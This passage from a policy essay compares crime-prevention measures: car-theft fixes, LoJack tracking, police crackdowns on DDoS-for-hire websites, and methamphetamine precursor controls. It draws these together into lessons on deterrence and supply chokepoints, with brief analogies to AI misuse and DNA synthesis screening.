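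The upgrade protects a car only if the driver locks it with the remote control, and many people use the switch on the door instead. This may be one reason the reduction was not larger. The comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one, because owners chose whether to visit a dealer. The institute allowed for differences such as the driver's age and the state where the car was kept, but could not measure how careful each owner was.

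Vandalism claims were 50% higher on the upgraded cars, probably because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine. Upgraded cars have a warning sticker on the window, which evidently did not deter everyone. A broken window costs much less than a stolen car, but an owner who upgraded could still end up with a repair bill.

### Why thefts fell on cars without the upgrade

Theft claims peaked in mid-2023. By December 2024 they had fallen by 71% for the eligible Hyundais and 68% for the eligible Kias, but they were still more than three times as common as for the average car.

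The upgrade's direct effect was too small to explain the decline in claims. About 40% of eligible cars had received it by the end of 2024, according to the institute's records, though the manufacturers had put the share at about 60% that July. If each upgraded car had 46% fewer claims, total claims would fall by 18% with 40% of cars upgraded and by 28% with 60%. Most of the decline must have another cause, and claims did fall on cars without the upgrade, especially in the second half of 2024.

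This looks like diffusion of benefits. The institute suggests that thieves heard about the upgrade and stopped trying these cars, including the ones that were still easy to steal. A thief who can't start two out of every three cars he breaks into may well decide that they aren't worth the trouble. But the craze may also have faded on its own, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Car theft was also falling overall. Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) mentions police action against theft rings and a weaker black market. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), total US vehicle thefts fell by 17% in 2024 and by 23% in 2025, to 659,880. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell faster than the rest. According to The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*, their share of all thefts fell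 from 21% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025.

Together these figures imply that thefts of all other makes fell by about 12% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. If many thieves had switched from Hyundais to Toyotas, thefts of other makes should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly as the upgrades spread. Some thieves could still have switched without reversing the general decline.

### Paying for the fix afterwards

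In December 2025 Hyundai and Kia settled with 35 state attorneys general, who alleged that thieves could bypass the software upgrade and often did. The companies agreed to offer owners, including those who already had the upgrade, a free metal guard for the ignition, and to put immobilisers in every future car they sell in the United States. They will also pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars were stolen or damaged by thieves, and $4.5 million towards the states' costs.

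The guards are by far the largest expense. The companies estimate that fitting them to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million. There are over 4 million such cars, according to *Hyundai, Kia Agree to Retrofit 4M US Vehicles to Address Theft Concerns* (Shepardson, 2025), so the guards would cost roughly $125 per car, at least twice what it cost to build an immobiliser into a Dutch car at the factory. The companies had already settled a class action for $200 million, and a federal appeals court revived further litigation in September 2026, according to *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026).

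Owners have one year from receiving notice to get the guard fitted, and if they respond as they did to the software, many will not do so. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042. A forecast that far ahead is little more than a guess, but old cars stay on the road for a long time, as the Dutch case shows.

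### Visible and hidden protection

A thief who can see which cars are protected can choose one that isn't, as happened with Britain's steering locks. If the protection is hidden, any car the thief picks might have it.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) tested this idea on LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, police remotely activate the transmitter and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has a LoJack, so thieves are no less likely to target it than a car without one. Any fall in theft must therefore come from thieves becoming warier of cars in general.

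A LoJack works mainly through deterrence, since it doesn't stop a thief from driving away. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had one, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research. They recovered 95% of stolen cars with a LoJack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. In Los Angeles, the signals also led police to 53 workshops breaking up stolen cars for parts. LoJack raises q in the formula for every car in the city, because any of them might have a transmitter.

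Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after LoJack arrived, while other crimes did not change much. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in central cities every three LoJacks prevented one theft a year. The Dutch immobiliser prevented one theft a year for roughly every 490 cars, so by these estimates a LoJack would be more than 100 times as effective. This is partly because a LoJack also protects many cars that don't have one, and because American city centres had a lot of car theft to prevent. LoJack operated in only 12 markets by the end of 1994, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

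In Mexico, by contrast, the same device was not a secret. From 2001 Ford put LoJacks in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of those cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. But thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52%, or 22 a year, so displacement offset about 18% of the reduction. The increase was largest in the nearest states. Thefts of other models did not clearly change, probably because the thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

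The programme still prevented about 97 thefts a year after subtracting the displaced ones, so visible protection was well worth having. But it made some other owners worse off, whereas other owners in Boston had benefited.

The Mexican data also suggest that a tracking service can keep deterring thieves after many owners have let it lapse. Ford paid for only the first year of the service, and 60% of owners then renewed it. Thefts were down by 51% in the first year and still down by 44% in the second. Thieves could not tell which owners had stopped paying, or perhaps did not know that any had.

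The immobiliser falls between the two. Thieves can't see it from the street, but a Dutch number plate shows roughly how old a car is, and a thief who knows about the 1998 rule can infer whether the car probably has one. Thieves seem to have switched less to the last cars built without the device than to older ones, perhaps because the newer cars looked just like protected cars. Proposals to keep secret which DNA suppliers are lax, covered in a later section, rely on the same reasoning.

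Hidden protection is hard to sell, however. NBER reports that a LoJack's owner and their insurer together get less than 10% of the benefit, while everyone else who parks in the city gets the rest for free. Ayres and Levitt estimate that one more LoJack is worth fifteen times its cost to society, and conclude that people will buy far too few. Some insurers offered discounts, but these were much smaller than the benefit to other drivers would justify. Advertising which cars have a LoJack gives buyers a better reason to want one, but it also sends some thieves to other people's cars. Ford tried this, hoping the device would sell more cars, but it didn't, and the company cancelled the programme in 2006 to save money.

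## Police action against DDoS-for-hire websites

LoJack raised a car thief's chance of arrest without changing the sentence for car theft. Most research on punishment suggests that raising the chance of arrest is the better way to deter crime. Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the chance of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's earlier work by the US Justice Department's research institute, calls the chance of getting caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent.

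The simple formula, q·S, treats the chance of being caught (q) and the length of the sentence (S) as interchangeable, so it must be missing something. One missing factor is probably that people care less about the distant future. The extra years of a longer sentence come at its end, while an arrest disrupts someone's life immediately. Beliefs may explain the rest, because someone who feels sure of getting away with a crime puts q at zero, which makes q·S zero whatever sentence a court could pass.

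Nagin's claim is about getting caught, whether or not a conviction follows. A police officer who visits a teenager's home to give a warning shows the teenager that the police know about the offence, even without a court case.

Deterrence depends on the risk people believe they are running. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that this perceived certainty matters most, but adds that researchers see deterrence as an expensive way to slightly improve compliance, and that other approaches can work as well or better for less money.

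Larger gains seem possible when police direct the threat of punishment at a few people. In focused deterrence, they identify the gangs or individuals behind much of a city's violence, tell them directly that further violence will bring a swift response, and offer help to those who want to stop. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021) combined 24 evaluations and found a moderate reduction in crime, though the more rigorous studies found smaller effects. A newer review of 50 controlled evaluations, nine of them randomised, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, found a 23% reduction relative to comparison groups. The programmes also involve social services and community groups, so fear of punishment can't explain the whole reduction.

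Focused deterrence depends on police knowing the offenders by name. Online, police usually start with a username, and its owner may live in another country. The best evidence on whether they can still deter people comes from a long campaign against websites that sell cyberattacks.

### What the websites sell

A distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS, sends so much junk traffic to a website or a home internet connection that it stops working. The sites that sell these attacks call themselves "stressers", implying that customers use them to test their own equipment. Most other people call them booters, because they boot their victims offline. A month of unlimited ten-minute attacks costs about $20, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. These attacks can disconnect a household, a school or a poorly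 defended business, but generally not a major website.

Booter customers need hardly any skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock their opponents offline to win. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal. Police think most customers are children, so they tend to pursue the operators instead. The customers are therefore mostly opportunistic attackers, and a booter gives them an ability they would otherwise lack, much as an AI model might do for a would-be hacker.

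Small obstacles put off many booter customers. *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, cites research on vDOS, a large booter that lost its PayPal accounts. Only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. In the formula, a slightly higher c was enough to deter most of the others. vDOS survived, and probably remained profitable until police in Israel arrested two men accused of running it.

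### Arrests, sentences and closures compared

Collier and colleagues studied which kinds of police action reduce attacks. Many booters bounce traffic off other people's badly configured computers. The researchers had five years of records from honeypots, decoys that look like such computers and log the victim whenever a booter tries to use them. They also had the running totals of attacks that many booters display on their websites as advertising.

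Nobody could run an experiment with a second internet as the control group. Instead the researchers built a statistical model of how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the upward trend, the time of year and the date of Easter, since attacks rise in the school holidays. Then they looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. They found five, and each began at about the time of a well-known event:

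| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent in weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Court sentences a man over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
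| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column is the size of each fall multiplied by its duration. HackForums, in the top row, was the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them, and its owner closed its booter section after a telephone call with an FBI agent. Perhaps most surprisingly, the closure had a larger total effect than the arrest of Webstresser's alleged administrators in four countries, apparently because new customers could no longer find a booter so easily.

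The Mirai figure is weaker evidence for sentencing than it looks, because other disruptive events happened at around the same time and the size of the fall varied greatly between countries. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. The longest sentence anyone on their list had to serve was 24 months, later cut to 21, for the teenager who ran the booter Titaniumstresser, and no detectable fall in attacks followed. Attacks did fall for three weeks after the vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence. These few cases prove little, but they fit the research on severity. Collier and colleagues also cite a study of online drug markets, where heavily reported sentences seem to have increased sales.

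Because the researchers found the dips first and matched them to events afterwards, and about a dozen candidate events took place in under three years, one or two of the matches could be coincidences. But differences between countries make a causal effect more believable. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia, as you would expect if Russian customers were less worried about extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge.

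Some customers moved to other booters. The FBI's operation in December 2018 closed two of the three largest, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Smaller booters gained customers too, but the influx sometimes overwhelmed them and their attacks stopped working properly.

From March 2019, the attack totals that booters reported rose again, while the honeypot counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues think that booters were switching to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that send traffic straight to the victim. Honeypots don't detect those attacks, so a study that used only honeypots would have overestimated how long the benefit lasted.

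### The warning advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts to warn people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets rose throughout 2017 and stopped rising when the adverts appeared. Collier and colleagues scaled the number of attacks in Britain and the United States to 100 in June 2016 and compared the trends. Britain's slope fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began to climb again a couple of months after the adverts ended.

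The comparison assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country. That seems reasonable for gamers and schoolchildren, and attacks do peak when people in the victim's country are awake. The comparison also covers only one campaign in one country, and Vu and colleagues note that results were mixed when other European police forces copied the campaign.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a story booter users told each other that booting is harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that the adverts deterred users in the classic sense, in which offenders weigh up a higher risk.

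The distinction hardly matters in the formula, because a person who learns that booting is a crime raises their estimate of q from zero. That can be a big change for the price of an advert, but it works only on people who didn't already know. It can't influence ransomware gangs or hostile states, which a later section covers.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began a much larger operation, seizing 49 domains (website addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. In May 2023 they seized 13 more domains. Vu and colleagues helped the police rank the booters beforehand and then measured the results. Their rather disappointing findings are more credible because working with the police might have tempted them to exaggerate the benefits.

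Anyone who tried to visit a seized site saw a warning page that the researchers hosted. *Taking Down Booters*, their summary of the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, mentions more than 20 million visits, but that figure counts individual requests, and one person loading a page can generate several. After grouping the requests and removing search engines and other bots, the researchers counted about 1.8 million ordinary visits.

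Few of these visitors behaved like experienced criminals. Only about 2% of recorded visits came through public proxies or similar services that hide a user's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. About three-quarters of the addresses visited only one seized site, so most customers may not have had another booter in mind.

Many operators recovered quickly. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending of the address. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of them had also been in the first wave. Operators also moved out of reach of the police, and the share of domains with American registrations fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second. AI companies face a similar problem when banned users return under new names, as a later section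 explains.

But most customers did not follow. The booters that returned after the first wave got 80–90% less traffic than the seized sites had before the seizure. The other 23 never came back, and at least two of their operators openly gave up, offering their source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work.

Vu and colleagues measured attacks using more than 47 million records from two honeypot networks, Hopscotch and AmpPot, and from Netscout, a company that protects networks against DDoS. They also visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded the totals they advertised. They estimated that attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave, for about six weeks at most.

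Christmas complicates this result. Police like to act in December because attacks usually surge in the holidays, but in some years they dip instead. The next table converts the study's regression coefficients into percentages and compares the first wave with the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures:

| Source | Christmas 2022, with seizures | Christmas 2021, without |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39% | −37% |
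| AmpPot | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout, other attacks | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In Hopscotch and in the third row, the fall was about as large in the year without seizures. AmpPot and the booters' own totals point more towards a real effect, and 2022 is the only year in which all four sources show a significant fall. Vu and colleagues reasonably treat their estimate as an upper bound, because it may include an ordinary Christmas lull as well as the effect of the seizures.

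The second wave had almost no measurable effect. The honeypot data are too noisy to show much, but Netscout's figures and the booters' own totals make a fall in attacks of more than about 10% unlikely. This wave was smaller, most of its targets had already shown that they would come back, and the operators who were easiest to discourage had left five months earlier.

### Fake booters run by the police

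Before the first wave, the NCA set up several websites that looked like booters. Customers who had lost their usual site could find one of these and register, but they then saw a warning instead of an attack menu. Police also visited a few of those who registered. In March 2023 the agency announced that it had been doing this.

Dutch police had already used a similar tactic against drug dealers. They secretly ran a market called Hansa while many users were moving there from AlphaBay, another market that police had just closed. The Dutch police wanted to collect evidence, while the NCA mainly wanted customers to stop trusting booters.

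A new customer has no good way to check who runs a booter, and has to hand over contact details and money before seeing an attack. Once customers know that some booters are fake, they have reason to suspect any unfamiliar one. Car thieves in Boston faced the same uncertainty because they couldn't tell which cars had a LoJack, and this protected cars without one. The uncertainty matters most just after police seize a booter, when customers are looking for a new site.

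Few people saw the fake sites, which drew about 7,000 visits in two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December 2022. Interest faded after about a week. The evidence that the fakes damaged trust comes mainly from online posts. Users of HackForums warned each other to stay away from such sites and discussed the risk of arrest, whereas five years earlier they had mostly mocked British police as incompetent. Messages in the seized booters' chat channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months.

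It is unclear how much of this the fakes caused. Traffic to the returning booters had already settled at a new low by the end of December 2022, almost three months before the NCA's announcement. Distrust of fake sites therefore can't explain much of the initial loss, unless customers had heard about the fakes before the announcement. Many customers may not have known the booters' new addresses.

The National Crime Agency (NCA) has kept trying to unnerve users. In July 2024 it took over a booter called DigitalStress after the arrest of a suspected controller. It published one of the messages it sent to users, which read, "We are watching you. Is it worth it?"

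### Seventy-five thousand warnings

The campaign, known as Operation PowerOFF, has shifted its focus further towards customers. In December 2024 police in 15 countries seized 27 booters and arrested three administrators. In April 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced a larger round of action. According to CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown*, authorities from 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests, served 25 search warrants and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters.

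Europol calls this a "prevention phase". The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) lists other measures, including adverts aimed at young people who search for booters, the removal of more than 100 addresses from search results, and warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay. Removing search results is closer to hardening than to deterrence because it makes booters harder to find. The closure of the HackForums section worked in much the same way.

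The seized databases contained more than 3 million user accounts, so the warnings went to at most about one account in 40. Only four people were arrested, and a customer's chance of punishment is still very small. A personal letter from the police may make that chance feel much larger, as in focused deterrence. But the New York subway robbers learned when the patrols were there, and booter customers may likewise notice that nothing happens to people who ignore the letter. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how the April warnings affected attacks.

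Booters still exist. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that it had more than 550,000 users and that the department had already seized one of its domains in 2022.

### Failure, or fewer casual customers?

The pessimistic view is that police keep closing websites and the market keeps recovering. A 20–40% fall in attacks for six weeks prevents only about 2–5% of a year's attacks. Police would need eight or nine equally successful waves of closures a year to keep attacks down permanently, and the second wave in 2023 had almost no effect.

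Vu and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that seizures won't stop committed operators, but argue that limiting DDoS attacks to skilled people would be a real gain. The sites that returned lost 80–90% of their traffic, which suggests that many casual customers gave up.

If so, there are two possible reasons why attacks recovered. The first is that casual customers never launched many of them. For about six weeks, most of the attack requests reaching one seized booter, around 500 a day, came from a single account, probably a reseller's. If a few accounts like that one remained, thousands of casual customers could leave the market with little effect on the number of attacks. The second is that casual customers moved to other booters. The two largest, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves, and small new ones made up the rest of the loss. The traffic figures can't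 distinguish between these explanations because they cover only the seized booters, their replacements and the police fakes. A count of active customers across the whole market could show whether casual customers left or switched booters.

The evidence so far supports the pessimists on the number of attacks, and the claim about casual customers is plausible but unproven. Timing seizures for the school holidays still seems worthwhile, because even six weeks with fewer attacks help then. The adverts have a better record for their cost, though most of the evidence comes from one British campaign.

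More recent figures fit the hopeful view somewhat better. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that the number of DDoS attacks is falling, partly because of police action, while very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers are making the attacks more intense. Fewer but more intense attacks could still do more harm overall. In August 2026, a single large attack disrupted several Norwegian government services for more than a day, which probably did more harm than a great many attacks that interrupt video games.

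## Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine

Many booter operators reopened within days because they needed only a new web address. Drug producers also need physical ingredients, which governments can try to cut off. The United States has tried this since 1989 with the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. The drug's producers ranged from people making small amounts at home to large trafficking organisations, so we can compare how the same controls affected amateurs and capable actors.

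### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain where many users depend on a few suppliers and have no easy substitute. Closing a supplier has little effect if its customers can buy from hundreds of others or easily switch to something else.

In the early 1990s, methamphetamine's key ingredient was a chokepoint in its supply. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that production of this ingredient was concentrated because it required a complex, large-scale industrial process. The other ingredients were poor targets because they had many substitutes and legitimate uses. The US government won close cooperation from Switzerland, India and the Czech government, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s*. In the 18 months to 1995, the US Drug Enforcement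 Administration (DEA) and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of the ingredient on its way to traffickers, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

A chokepoint raises c in the formula for every producer at once, much as a software fix goes to every customer. A producer can't avoid it by moving elsewhere.

### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the government disrupted the supply of the ingredient, partly by closing a company that had been diverting it to drug producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects by comparing Californian records from before and after the disruption, including hospital admissions, arrests and drug tests of people under arrest.

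| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

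Hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change, which suggests that the shortage caused the fall, rather than an unrelated trend. Admissions for alcohol rose slightly and arrests for cannabis increased, so a few users may have switched.

The share of arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. Perhaps the drug caused less crime than police believed, or perhaps some users stole more to pay the higher price.

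It is also unclear which government action caused the fall, because a federal law that tightened control of the ingredient also took effect in 1995. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) count the law and the closure as two separate successes. But these are probably two measurements of the same fall, because the effects in California are almost identical. Hospital admissions fell by 48% in the research on the law and by 50% in the research on the closure, and arrests fell by 51% and 50%.

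### Recovery time as a measure of success

The time supply took to recover is a more useful measure of the 1995 action than whether it recovered at all, a test the action fails. Together with the size of the fall, recovery time shows how much harm the action prevented. If hospital admissions fell by half and then rose steadily to their earlier level over 18 months, the shortage prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. For comparison, the closure of the HackForums section, the most effective action against booters in the earlier table, was equivalent to about four weeks without attacks.

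This estimate may be too low. Methamphetamine use had been rising before the shortage, so although admissions had returned to their old level by the end of 1996, they were probably still lower than they would have been without the shortage.

In a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia called the action "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They attributed the success to the highly concentrated supply of the ingredient and warned that it might be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin.

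Later research suggests the reverse. Giommoni and colleagues report that controls on methamphetamine ingredients typically worked for between four months and two years, whereas a 1989 law disrupted heroin for two to five years and a 2006 rule on one chemical used for cocaine apparently reduced supply for at least seven years. They attribute the difference to methamphetamine producers being able to change ingredients or relocate more easily. If so, recovery time depends on how good the substitutes are as well as how many suppliers there are.

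The cocaine result needs more support before anyone relies on it. Giommoni and colleagues themselves call for extraordinary evidence and suggest checking whether other countries that import South American cocaine had a shortage at the same time.

Of the 37 controls and closures in the review, 14 worked and 23 did not. Those that failed tended to restrict chemicals that producers weren't using, affect only small producers, or leave another source open. The first US law, for example, covered the ingredient only in bulk, so producers turned to products that contained it. Later laws restricted some of those products and exempted others, and producers moved to the exempt ones. The market usually recovered within two years. Federal controls took effect in 1989, 1995, 1996–97, 2000 and 2006, so the gaps between them were often longer than that.

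### Restrictions at the pharmacy

By the early 2000s, many small producers were getting their main ingredient from cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer could buy, and most states also required customers to show identification. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended similar rules to the whole country during 2006.

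Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could separate the effect of the laws from the national trend, much as the Dutch researchers had done with immobilisers. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. The fall was 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for medium-sized ones and 22% for the largest, though the last figure was not statistically significant. These figures count laboratories that police discovered. Because the sales records also helped police find some producers, the true fall may have been slightly larger.

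The controls do not seem to have affected the price or use of methamphetamine much. Estimates of the change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 per gram, compared with an average price of $49. Dobkin and colleagues found no reduction in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in drug arrests.

The laws cut production capacity within the states by about 26%, but US laboratories of all sizes supplied less than half of the methamphetamine Americans used. By a rough calculation, the laws therefore removed only about a tenth of the total supply, which producers elsewhere could replace.

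In its official history, the DEA (2026) credits the 2005 law and its own enforcement with substantially reducing both domestic production and use. There is good evidence that production fell, but Dobkin and colleagues found no sign that the sales restrictions reduced use.

*Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that laboratory incidents declined through 2007 and then rose again as producers found new ways to obtain and use the medicines. Mississippi responded in 2010 by requiring a prescription for them. The number of laboratories discovered there fell by at least half, but Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

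Small American laboratories almost disappeared. Police recorded nearly 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and 890 in 2019, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market*. The sales restrictions don't explain the whole decline, because Mexican organisations were also selling a purer drug at a lower price. Many amateurs may have stopped because buying methamphetamine had become easier than making it.

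### Production moves to Mexico

Giommoni and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr that estimated how much imports weakened the controls' effect. The state and federal restrictions raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114–190%. The imported share of the drug rose from about 60% to 75–85% in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest away. The extra imports cancelled 62–83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused. Dobkin and colleagues could not detect any price rise, so imports may have cancelled even more of it.

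By comparison, displacement offset only about 18% of the fall in thefts of Mexican Fords with LoJack. The two percentages measure different things, but they fit the expectation that organised groups with a good alternative will use it. Some of those groups were already producing methamphetamine on a large scale in Mexico, so they could expand without having to learn how to make the drug.

Action against large suppliers worked better in Mexico too. In 2007 the authorities closed a pharmaceutical company that had been supplying producers. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 35%. Some of the effect on use remained in 2014, although Giommoni and colleagues say such effects usually last two years at most. But Mexico was tightening its rules at about the same time, so the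 closure may not have caused the whole decline.

Even so, supply recovered. DEA data in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* show that between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Because 2007 was a year of shortage, the comparison exaggerates the change, but 92% is about as pure as the drug was before the 1995 action. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* put average purity above 90% through 2017. Users may get a weaker product, since Shover and Koncsol, in *Insights from quantitative testing of street-level illicit drug samples in Los Angeles*, found an average purity of 57%.

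Nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States now comes from Mexico, according to a DEA assessment quoted in NewsNation's *DEA: Cartels now growing coca in Mexico*. In July 2026 federal agents reported an "unprecedented surge" of the drug in one Florida county. Hussey (2026), in *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County as rising cocaine prices push users*, links the surge to the rising price of cocaine. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) finds that traffickers still change their ingredients in response to regulation and that production is spreading to new regions.

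### What the controls achieved

The 1995 action reduced the number of people who went to hospital for more than a year. That was a benefit even though methamphetamine later became available again.

The retail laws made methamphetamine harder for amateurs to produce, which was worthwhile even though total use did not fall. Home laboratories can explode, and they expose children to toxic chemicals. In WAMC's *Mexican Ice Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007), a Missouri detective said that both dangers had declined. He also said that dealing with a laboratory took him more than six hours, while arresting and processing a dealer could take as little as two.

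The same detective worried that the Mexican trade could lead to more violence because it involved more money and organised cartels. Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, which restricted the medicines in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but found that organised criminals and foreign groups became more involved. The restrictions may not have caused this, because large groups can also take over a market by being more efficient.

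The controls also inconvenience people with colds, who still have to ask for medicine at the counter long after most small laboratories have gone. Blemings and Cunningham (2024) aptly titled their review of this research *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*.

A defender also needs the power to act at the chokepoint. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that a limited number of suppliers provide the ingredients for the opioid fentanyl. Most of the high-risk shipments come from China, so the United States cannot simply close the suppliers, as it did with suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995.

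### A market and a single attack

Supply recovers in a drug market because customers keep paying. A shortage raises the price, which increases B for anyone who finds a way around the control. If police arrest that producer, the next one can still meet the same demand. Other producers also learn what works from those who succeed.

Someone planning a mass attack has no customers, so a shortage does not make the attack more rewarding, and nobody is waiting to take over if the plan collapses. Suppose a control on an essential material delays a small group by 18 months, with a 5% chance each month that police find the group or its members fall out or lose interest. About 60% of such plots would end before the delay did. The 5% is invented, but even if the figure were much lower, the delay would be more valuable against such a group than in a drug market, where new producers would replace those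 who left.

This is the best argument for using chokepoints against catastrophic misuse, for example by checking orders at companies that make synthetic DNA. Excluding amateurs also matters more when a single success could kill thousands of people. The pharmacy laws did little to reduce drug use because large producers replaced the lost supply, but a skilled terrorist group has no reason to carry out the attacks that amateurs had to abandon.

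The argument has two weaknesses. First, mass attacks are rare, so there is little evidence on how often blocked attackers try again, and an ideological group may be more patient than the example assumes. Second, a chokepoint is least effective against the attackers who can do the most harm. Large methamphetamine producers turned to other ingredients and other countries, and a state with its own laboratories may not need the supplier.

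## Airport metal detectors and aircraft hijacking

Unlike drug producers, aircraft hijackers do not serve a market. Many were also more committed than the car thieves and booter customers discussed in earlier sections, and some were terrorists. In the early 1970s the United States made hijacking harder with metal detectors and riskier with air marshals, long prison sentences and an agreement with Cuba. American hijackings almost stopped, but so much changed in little more than two years that it is hard to tell which measure caused the decline.

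### The hijacking wave

The first hijacking of an American airliner was in May 1961, on a flight from Miami to Key West that ended up in Cuba. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted eight US hijackings through 1967 and 124 in the next five years. The rest of the world had 174 in the same five years.

At first most American hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. The risk was small, since in 1968 the authorities caught only 15% of hijackers within a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened a task force in February 1969. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), the airlines had enough political influence to block anything that inconvenienced their customers, so the task force needed measures that most travellers would not notice. In 1970 the major airlines began using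 weapon detectors, but only on passengers who matched a profile of a typical hijacker.

Stronger measures followed. Most of the dates below come from *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), and Landes is the source for the air marshals.

| Date | Measure | Approach |
|---|---|---|
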